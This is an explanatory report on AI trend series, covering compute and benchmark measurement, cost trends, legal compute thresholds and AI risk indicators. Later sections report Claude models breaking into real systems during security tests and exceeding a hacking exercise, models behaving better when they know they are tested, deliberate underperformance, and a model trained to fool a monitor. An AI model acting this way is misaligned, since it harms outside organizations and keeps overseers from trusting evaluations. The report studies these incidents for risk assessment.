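# Long-run AI trend series as reference points for judging AI progress and risk

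## What AI trend series are and why people want fixed reference points

An AI trend series is a run of measurements of one quantity in artificial intelligence, repeated over years by methods alike enough that the results make a single line. Two nonprofits, Epoch AI and METR, and Stanford University's AI Index keep the best-known ones. People use the lines to forecast, to invest and to win arguments. Some also want a reference point from them, meaning a fixed record against which anyone can judge the present without trusting to memory. (This has nothing to do with the "anchoring" of psychology, a bias in which an arbitrary first number drags later estimates toward it.)

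Many of the lines rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score AI models, and because the problems stay the same, a score from 2023 and a score from 2025 compare directly. That works until the best models get nearly everything right. At that point the benchmark no longer tells them apart, and researchers call it saturated. Saturation can come quickly. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding skill, performance went from 60% to near 100% of the human baseline in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). (HAI is the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI.)

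Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, has no such ceiling. The largest training run listed among Epoch AI's key findings, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Growth is often easier to picture as a doubling time, which is ln 2 / ln g years for a quantity that grows by a factor of g each year. Fivefold growth gives a doubling time of 0.43 years, or a little over five months. The ends of the interval give six months and about four and a half.

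### Who keeps the series

Epoch AI began in 2021 as volunteers collecting data on hundreds of machine learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. Its *2022 impact report* dates the formal founding to April 2022. Epoch AI's main database now covers more than 3,200 systems going back to 1950, so the entries for systems from before 2021 were compiled retrospectively. Other datasets cover chips, data centers, company finances and scores on more than 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI evaluates new models regularly instead of publishing a yearly edition, and anyone can download the data. It has partnered with Stanford's AI Index and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

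METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an organization founded in 2023, with about 30 staff in Berkeley, California. Its best-known series tracks the time horizon of AI agents, which are models working on their own with software tools. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The series starts with models from 2019, and METR adds to it at irregular intervals. The log on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows additions between one day and ten weeks apart from March 2025 to May 2026. METR tells readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a New York Times story, describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying the chart closely while AI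 companies try to beat one another's scores.

Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) dates the AI Index to 2017. The report is yearly, but one year between 2017 and 2026 had no edition. The ninth edition came out on 13 April 2026, and AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026) lists its chapters, which range from research and technical performance to medicine, education and public opinion. The intended readers are policymakers, executives, journalists, researchers and the public. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) names The New York Times, Bloomberg and The Guardian among the outlets that cite the index, and Accenture, IBM, Wells Fargo and Fidelity among the companies its editors had briefed.

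These sources share some data. Epoch AI supplies data to the AI Index and takes the figures on its *METR Time Horizons* page directly from METR's analysis. If the same trend appears in two of the three sources, both may be reporting a single measurement.

### How a moving sense of normal hides change

People want a fixed record because they worry about normalization, in which repeated exposure makes something once striking seem ordinary. A shifting baseline is one way this can happen. People compare the present with what they have recently lived through, so their point of comparison moves forward over time.

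People who judge change against recent memory can miss how much has accumulated. If a place warms by 0.04 °C every year and its people compare each summer with what they remember from about five years before, they notice a gap of 0.2 °C. The gap they notice is the same after 75 years, when the place is 3 °C hotter than it was at the start.

The best measurement of the effect comes from a study of weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected every tweet with a location in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, a total of 2.18 billion posts from 12.8 million users. They identified tweets about weather with a word list, checked the sorting by hand on 6,000 tweets, and used the number of weather tweets in each county each week to measure how remarkable people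 found that week's temperature.

They then needed to separate unusual weather from weather that had become usual. As a reference, they used each county's average temperature for each week of the year over 1981–1990. Since then, some counties had warmed a good deal in some weeks of the year, while others had barely warmed or had cooled. The researchers could therefore test whether people commented less on the same departure from the old average when they had already experienced it for years. Their model controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, lasting differences between counties, regional seasons and nationwide changes from year to year.

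It did draw less comment. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C colder than the reference set people talking at first, but after more than five straight years of such cold it no longer stood out. In hot and humid weeks the interest faded faster still, though with a smaller sample and wider error bars. From the cold weeks Moore and colleagues worked out the baseline that people were implicitly using. It is a weighted average of past temperatures T:

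baseline in year y = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

The weights w add up to one, and each reflects how strongly weather from a given number of years ago reduced comment on present weather. So "normal" meant roughly the past two to eight years, with years two to four counting most.

Moore and colleagues tested whether people stopped remarking on cold because it bothered them less, for example if they had bought better coats. They used two standard tools for rating emotional tone to score tweets that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, and the effect was just as strong after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after people had stopped being surprised by the weather and commenting on it.

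Finally, the researchers applied the moving baseline to 40 climate simulations of the century under a high-emissions scenario. The warming is very large relative to a fixed 1981–2010 average but hovers slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline, by which the country would seem colder than expected in an average of 26% of years.

That is strong evidence about what people remark on but much weaker evidence about what they believe, because the tweets did not measure belief in climate change or support for any policy. Moore and colleagues did run one simple regression of county-level belief on local temperatures, and found a link with anomalies measured from the moving baseline. But they call the result initial, and a comparison between counties cannot show anyone changing their mind. They also point out that average temperature may be a special case, since storms, floods and wildfires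 are harder to get used to. A fixed record might solve the problem the study documents, but the study did not test this, since nobody in the data was looking at a chart.

The two-to-eight-year window also doesn't carry straight over to AI. If people compared training compute with its level even two years earlier, fivefold annual growth would always put it at 25 times that baseline, and every new frontier model would look extraordinary. For AI progress to seem ordinary, either the baseline must move within months, or people must be judging something other than the quantity on the chart, such as whether a chatbot has improved at the few things they ask of it. Both explanations seem plausible, and we can't choose between them using tweets about cold weeks. People may also stop marveling at a translation tool because it works and has done no harm, which is not a mistake. We can't tell from a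 capability chart whether people have become used to a technology for that reason or have grown used to a danger.

### The argument for a fixed record, link by link

The case for trend series as a remedy is a chain of four claims:

1. The record stays comparable from year to year.
2. The people whose judgment matters see it.
3. They read it correctly.
4. It changes their judgment.

Each link can fail while the others hold, and the rest of this report tests them. The losses also multiply. If half of all officials see a perfectly comparable record, half of those read it correctly, and half of those who read it correctly change their view, the record has changed the views of one official in eight.

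It is already getting harder to compare new measurements with old ones. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The next METR *Progress Report* (2026), for December to February, already described the larger set as nearly saturated. In March METR corrected a modeling mistake that had affected its measurements, and in May it added a notice that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. METR publishes a dated log of these changes, which is good practice, but the latest measurements, which people most want to compare with the past, are also the most likely to change. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting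 harder to measure.

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index to allow comparisons over periods long enough for any single benchmark to saturate. The index puts 41 benchmarks on one scale by comparing their difficulty, using results from models tested on more than one of them.

The people who maintain long-run AI trend series get plenty of press, but coverage of a report doesn't necessarily show readers its long-run trends. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page quotes two articles from April 2026 about the new edition. Forbes reported a sharp rise in the use of AI in medicine, and The Hill reported the gap between experts' and the public's views, along with a slight increase in nervousness. Those are reasonable things to report, but the quoted passages cover this year's news without showing where the field stood in 2017. An annual report can easily become one more recent event that shifts readers'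 sense of what is normal.

AI trend charts are harder to read correctly than they look, and METR's time horizon chart is an obvious example. METR explains on its page that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can work unattended for two hours (it refers to the time a human expert would need), and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The slope is also misreported. The New York Times story gives a doubling time of roughly seven months for the trend METR first found, and three to four months for more recent models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, attributes a four-month doubling to the original plot. Doubling every seven months means growth of about 3.3 times in a year, compared with eight times for doubling every four months. A reader who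 applies the four-month figure to the original trend will also miss that the pace has picked up, which is arguably the most important thing on the chart.

Readers can also easily mistake a difference between two series for a change in the trend. The 2026 AI Index puts growth in the computing power behind AI models at about 3.3 times a year since 2022, while Epoch AI's figure is fivefold. The two figures have different starting years, and Epoch AI's covers only the training of frontier language models, so the lower figure does not by itself show a slowdown.

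The claim that a record changes people's judgment has the least evidence behind it. In the New York Times story, corporate chiefs make radical shifts in strategy over what AI might eventually do, and Chris Painter, METR's president, says 2026 was the first year in which the full automation of AI research felt possible within the year. Painter helps run the organization that makes the chart, so his reaction is weak evidence of how it affects everyone else. Among outsiders, the story describes optimists who take the chart's line as proof that machines with general human abilities are close, worriers who take it as evidence of approaching catastrophe, and others who looked to it only to confirm what they already believed.

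Skeptics of the AI coding boom also cited a METR result, from a randomized trial published in 2025. Software developers in the trial were 19% slower with AI tools, though they thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. In an early 2026 follow-up, METR estimated that AI tools probably made developers about 20% faster.

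## Choosing what to count: physical inputs or test scores

The main choice in starting an AI trend series is whether to count what goes into the systems (computing power, chips, electricity, money) or what comes out, which in practice mostly means benchmark scores. No current series has all four things a lasting reference point needs: a unit that stays fixed, a scale without a ceiling, data that outsiders can get, and a measure close to what people care about.

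Benchmark scores are much closer than physical inputs to what people care about. People learn more about a model from hearing that it can solve competition mathematics problems than from hearing that its training took 10^26 operations. The data are also fairly easy to get, since anyone with access to a model can run the test. But scores have a ceiling, and a benchmark stops tracking progress once models get close to it. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and Stanford HAI (2026) reports that some tests that researchers meant to last for years saturate in months.

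A benchmark can also be too hard to show progress. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder competition test. A chart of the competition test would have shown almost no progress up to that date, when GSM8K scores already had almost no room left to rise. Maintaining a benchmark series therefore requires adding tests. Epoch AI began tracking nine more in June 2026 and another 13 by 8 July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

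Training compute has no maximum score, and its unit doesn't change, much as the carbon dioxide record has always used parts per million. Epoch AI can also estimate how much arithmetic it took to train a system from the 1950s using a published description, whereas nobody can give that system a modern exam. Compute does badly on the other two tests, because developers often keep the figure to themselves and it is only distantly related to anything a user would notice.

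### Two ways to estimate training compute

Sometimes a developer publishes the number and Epoch AI copies it into its database. Otherwise, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, its staff mainly use two methods. One counts the arithmetic from the model's design and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Running the model on a token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, N counts only those.

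Take the model from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It had 213 million parameters. Its makers trained it for 300,000 steps on 25,000 tokens at a time, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. The formula gives:

6 × (2.13 × 10^8) × (7.5 × 10^9) ≈ 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP

Epoch AI instead added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in word-lookup tables, which the formula counts even though a lookup takes no arithmetic. Without them, the formula gives 6.8 × 10^18.

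The other method needs no knowledge of the model's design, only of the machines:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for memory and for each other. In large training runs it is typically 30–50%. Epoch AI's example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning one V100 chip for 2,500 days or 2,500 of them for one day. A V100 can do 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With an assumed utilization of 30%:

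2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilization, the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilization. In its analysis of what drives compute growth, only 22 models had utilization estimates. Other missing details can require a bigger guess. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the reported hardware was one V100 for one week, but the number format was left out, and that alone could change the answer fourfold.

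Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, each with a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, a factor of 3 is about eight months of growth and a factor of 31 is just over two years. GPT-4's estimate is speculative because Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, so it could be off by about two years of growth in either direction.

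The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. Random errors partly cancel over many models, and an error of the same proportion in every estimate would raise or lower the whole line without changing the growth rate. But the growth rate will be wrong if the error grows with time, as would happen if developers disclose less every year and Epoch AI's guesses about the undisclosed figures are consistently too high or too low.

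When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI may estimate a model's compute from its test scores. It plots benchmark scores against compute for models where it knows both, fits a curve for each benchmark, and uses the curves to estimate how much compute would explain the undisclosed model's scores. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap, but it means that a series meant to measure inputs is partly based on outputs. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these estimates from any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores, since the result would be circular.

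### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, has the newest rates for training compute and chip sales. Emberson measured the total capacity of AI chips, old and new, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI also tracks the record computing capacity at a single site, and its *AI energy use* has the single-site record for power.

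| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 | 5 November 2026 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 | 5 November 2026 |
| Total computing capacity of AI chips | 3.3× | 7 months | since 2022 | undated |
| Largest data center, computing capacity | 3.3× | 7 months | since August 2024 | data to May 2026 |
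| Largest data center, power capacity | 2.3× | 10 months | since mid-2024 | 4 September 2026 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | since 2023 | 5 November 2026 |

Epoch AI supplies data to the AI Index, so the index's figure of 3.3-fold growth since 2022 very likely comes from Emberson's. If so, the index's figure measures the world's stock of chips.

The rates can be used to check one another. If the largest site's computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and its power grows 2.3-fold, computing per watt must grow about 43% a year, and Epoch AI separately puts the improvement in energy efficiency at roughly 40%. If training compute grows fivefold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, training costs should rise about 3.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI's own figure is 3.5. This agreement suggests the arithmetic is sound, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between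 two organizations would be, because Epoch AI compiled all of these numbers and tracks the sites' computing capacity and power from the same satellite images and permits.

The largest known site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. In September 2024, the largest known site had the capacity of 100,000. All the world's AI data centers together could draw about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak electricity use. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

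A broader measure can hide how fast AI is growing. Electricity demand from data centers rose 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for electricity demand worldwide, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Even the 17% figure makes AI's growth look slower than it is, because it includes data centers that do other work.

Compute has no ceiling as a scale, but its growth probably has limits. Training runs cannot keep growing fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold unless developers train for longer or take a bigger share of the chips. Epoch AI finds that frontier training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and that developers will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). The top labs still leave a lot of the world's AI compute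 to others, according to Epoch AI, but they may take much more of it within a few years. After that, their growth would depend more directly on how fast the world makes chips. If growth in training compute slows in 2027 or 2028, these limits are the first explanation to consider, before a lack of new ideas in AI research.

### A fixed unit that buys more every year

The most serious objection to using input series as reference points is that what people get from a floating-point operation changed between 1950 and 2026, even though the operation itself did not.

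The clearest evidence comes from prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for an average of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

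That example works out at about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. This fits their finding that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but less than fivefold a year after two years. A chart that tracked only newly reached scores would badly overstate the general rate.

Cheaper chips explain little of the fall in cost. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year and the cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold, the computation used for each answer has fallen nearly ninefold, assuming sellers' profit margins have not changed. Those margins may well have changed, though. Nils H. Lehr, an early commenter on the post, pointed out that AI companies run at a loss, so their investors could be subsidizing part of the drop.

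Other estimates vary widely. An earlier one from Epoch AI put the yearly fall in prices at 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about threefold on another. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and found a much slower decline. Adjusted for model quality, prices per token fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Prices per completed task stopped falling, because newer models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

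Much of the gap between halving and a 13-fold fall probably comes from whose costs the researchers counted. Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model that could reach a given score, while Zhu followed what sellers across the market charged for a given quality. A customer who always wants the newest model may never see the 13-fold drop. Zhu also found a problem that affects any price series built on benchmarks. Some benchmarks are flagged for contamination because their questions may have leaked into training data. Dropping those benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models but moved the price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the headline figure.

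All of those are prices for running a model. For training, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement from Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Ranking models by training compute alone would put those Claude models behind a system from the year before.

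A count of pretraining alone (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) also misses other uses of compute, such as reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards the good attempts. This happens after pretraining, so 6 × N × D leaves it out if D covers only the pretraining text. Epoch AI records the compute for fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) in a separate column, and it relies partly on developers' own wording to tell the stages apart. Two developers who do the same thing but describe it differently could end up with different totals. Anthropic's 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to compare with older figures that don't.

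The other is computation at the time of use. In Epoch AI's benchmark data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% on OTIS Mock AIME without extended reasoning, 47% with a budget of 16,000 tokens to reason before answering, and 58% with 64,000. Training compute was identical in all three cases. Models designed to reason like this arrived in September 2024, and frontier scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have since risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. Epoch AI still draws training compute as one steady fivefold trend since 2020, so someone tracking only that trend would have missed the change.

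Even chip counts can change in meaning over time. Epoch AI makes no adjustment for number format, so a low-precision operation counts the same as a high-precision one, even though it takes fewer resources. Operations per second are also a poor guide to how well chips run AI agents, because that depends on memory and on how quickly chips can exchange data as well. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

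### What developers disclose

Anthropic's statement is more than outsiders often get, but it is hard to chart because it only gives an upper limit for "most" of a year's models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that the largest models could have exceeded that limit without contradicting the statement. Other developers' papers sometimes give total training compute, or enough detail about the chips and training time to calculate it. For many important models, only secondhand reporting is available.

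Records of training compute are less reliable when developers don't disclose details. A confident estimate spans a factor of nine from the bottom of its range to the top, while a speculative one spans a factor of nearly a thousand. Models missing from the record may be a bigger problem than models with vague estimates. A year of fivefold growth from Grok 4 would put the largest training run at about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, yet Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Growth may have slowed, or someone may have trained a much larger model without disclosing it, and we can't tell which from the published data.

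In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) and her colleagues at the data publisher Our World in Data argue that this would be easy to fix if developers published the compute behind each of their models. Other kinds of openness, such as public reporting of security incidents, take time to set up, but companies already know how much compute they used.

Data centers are harder to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks their size, power and construction using satellite images and permits, which don't require the developer's cooperation. But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are used to train a new model or answer customers' questions.

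### Compute figures in law

Governments have used compute as a reference point by writing thresholds into their AI rules. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it gives the developer extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed later that year, uses 10^26 to define a frontier model and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total.

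Compute is attractive as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Test scores are available only once the model exists, and by then it may be too late to take precautions.

The objection is that such thresholds go out of date in two opposite ways. As training runs grow, a threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models starts to cover ordinary ones. Grok 4's training compute was already 50 times the European threshold, and Epoch AI expects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 operations by 2030. Meanwhile, as developers get more out of each operation, models with worrying abilities can fall below the threshold. Commenting on the Anthropic statement, backslashN raised this concern that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters would miss dangerous work on smaller ones. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models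 able to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

Raising the threshold helps with the first problem but makes the second worse. The EU gave the European Commission the power to amend its threshold, which is sensible for a law, but a number that officials revise to keep up with the industry can't serve as a fixed record of the industry's progress. Charts should therefore keep showing the old thresholds after the law changes.

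### Which series for which job

Input series suit questions about the scale of AI development, such as how much larger it is than in 2020, whether the power grid can supply it, and when its growth has to slow. They are also better than test scores for a trend line that someone will still want to extend in 2040. Training compute is the best input to track while developers disclose enough to estimate it. If disclosure keeps getting worse, data center capacity is a safer choice. Spending is the least consistent unit, since a dollar buys about 50% more computing power each year, but it is easy to understand and listed companies have to report it.

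Benchmarks suit questions about ability over a year or two, and comparisons between models on sale at the same time. The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score is a useful compromise between physical inputs and test scores. It stays close to what people care about, and it can keep falling long after the best models answer every question correctly. But if the benchmark's questions have leaked into training data, the cost trend is less reliable too.

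The most dangerous choice for a record meant to resist a shifting baseline would be an input series that readers mistake for a measure of ability. It would look steady even in years when each operation yielded much more ability than before. A chart of training compute should therefore include dated examples of what models could do, with the cost of each task then and now.

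## Deciding whether to track capability or danger

Even a perfect measure of ability would not measure danger. How much harm a model does also depends on what it tends to do, on the safeguards around it, on who can use it and on how exposed the rest of the world is. Take an invented case in which criminals use a model to break into companies:

successful attacks = attempts × share that get past safeguards × share the model can carry out × share of targets still exposed

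| Situation | Attempts | Get past safeguards | Model can carry out | Targets exposed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 50 |
| Capability doubles, safeguards improve | 1,000 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| Capability flat, model stolen | 3,000 | 100% | 20% | 50% | 300 |

If the developer improves its filters along with its model, attacks fall by 60% even though the capability chart shows a doubling. If someone instead steals the original model and posts it online, the filters are gone and three times as many people attempt attacks, so attacks rise sixfold while the capability chart stays flat. The same calculation applies to a model that misbehaves on its own, with its attempts in the first column.

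A more capable model attracts more users, including malicious ones, and may be better at evading monitoring. Rising capability will therefore often increase risk, but the capability trend alone doesn't show by how much.

Safeguards can also fail without outsiders noticing. Anthropic has filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. No capability chart would have shown the gap. A test of the filters could have missed it too, since they may have worked perfectly wherever they were switched on. (The 133 million is a count of unfiltered chats, and doesn't tell us whether anyone in them asked about weapons.)

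### What the risk indicators count

An alternative to tracking capability is to use a risk indicator, which is meant to measure danger directly. Several kinds exist, and all are harder than benchmarks to keep comparable over time.

Incident counts are the most familiar. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that relies heavily on news stories and submissions, recorded 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4% more than the year before. It's hard to know what to make of that increase, because a recorded incident needs more than a harmful event:

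recorded incidents = uses of AI × harmful events per use × share noticed × share reported

If twice as many people use AI, or journalists become twice as interested in it, the count of reported incidents doubles even though no system has become more dangerous.

A company's internal counts have the same problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it came across transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked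 out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude's review of those found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The count rose by a third because Anthropic expanded its search. The rate fell from about 2 per 100,000 transcripts to less than 1 per 100 million because most of the added transcripts came from activities where such a break-in was much less likely. Neither change was caused by a change in the models' behavior. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they are closer to one repeated failure than to four independent ones.

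A measured rate of misbehavior avoids some of this, because researchers choose the number of trials in advance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with real internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent.

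This rate is alarming, but it would make a poor first point for a trend series. It applies to a model with its safeguards off and a hacking task to do, and most use involves neither. AISI has also stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cyber tests, so if the next model affects no outsiders, that may only be because it couldn't reach any. Researchers would also need roughly 170 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 21% to 10%.

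An even more awkward problem is that AI systems, according to METR, are typically aware when they are being tested and behave better as a result. METR is considering more realistic simulations, and tools that detect when a model is reasoning about being tested. Companies also publish alignment benchmarks, which are supposed to show whether models behave as intended. Similarly, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training improved the models' behavior or just taught them to do well on these benchmarks.

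Capability tests are less vulnerable here. A model that solves a hard problem, without cheating or having seen the answer, has shown that it can solve it. A model that behaves well for 43 runs has not shown that it will behave well when it thinks nobody is checking. (Models may also underperform on purpose in capability tests, and METR monitors for this, but that makes a score too low rather than too high.)

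Safeguard tests measure how often a filter or monitor catches bad behavior, but results from different years are hard to compare because the models trying to evade the safeguards change. In METR's early experiments, models with longer time horizons were better both at monitoring other models and at evading monitors. METR also reports that a model with 8 billion parameters learned to fool a monitor based on the much larger GPT-4o after training directly against that monitor. A monitor that caught 95% of last year's attempts may therefore catch a smaller share this year, even if it hasn't changed. A useful series would have to test each year's safeguards against that year's models, so its results would reflect changes in both.

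The remaining indicators summarize people's judgment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts gives AI companies letter grades. Disclosure is worth encouraging, but a company can earn a better grade by disclosing more without becoming safer. The institute has also revised its list of indicators between editions, so a change in grade may partly reflect the revisions.

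Expert risk estimates depend heavily on wording. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome arising specifically from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. An annual survey that kept the same question could still reveal a large shift in opinion, but a move from 5% to 7% would mean very little.

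Clocks are the least useful for measurement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has kept its Doomsday Clock since 1947, and its experts now weigh nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI to set a single time. Outsiders can't recalculate that time or work out how much of a change was due to AI. Clocks do attract press coverage, at least until people get used to them.

### METR's October 2026 review

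AI companies combine several kinds of evidence when they rate the risk from their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes separate claims about ability, tendencies and safeguards when it assesses misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. It argues that models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely, and that safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from several other forms of misalignment. Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

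Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

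The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says the company's feedback changed none of its conclusions. The conclusions are so unflattering that the veto probably did not soften them much. The limited access seems a bigger weakness, because the reviewers had no independent way to check what Anthropic had written.

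METR's 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk also relied partly on the limited capabilities of the model, Claude Opus 4. Models have become much more capable since then, so this argument is weaker than it was.

This gives capability trends a more specific use as warnings. If risk is low because models can't yet do the dangerous thing, a capability trend helps to estimate how long that reason will last. For a capability that grows exponentially:

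time left = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ present level)

Suppose models would become dangerous at a time horizon eight times the present one. That is three doublings away, which would take 21 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 12 months if it doubles every four. The factor of eight is made up, and the real factor is the main unknown. It surely differs between dangers such as sabotaging research and breaking into a bank.

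Crossing that level would not by itself mean catastrophe, but safety would then depend on the models' tendencies and on safeguards, where METR found the evidence much less convincing. A capability chart can show when limited capability is no longer enough to ensure safety, but not whether the models' tendencies or the safeguards are.

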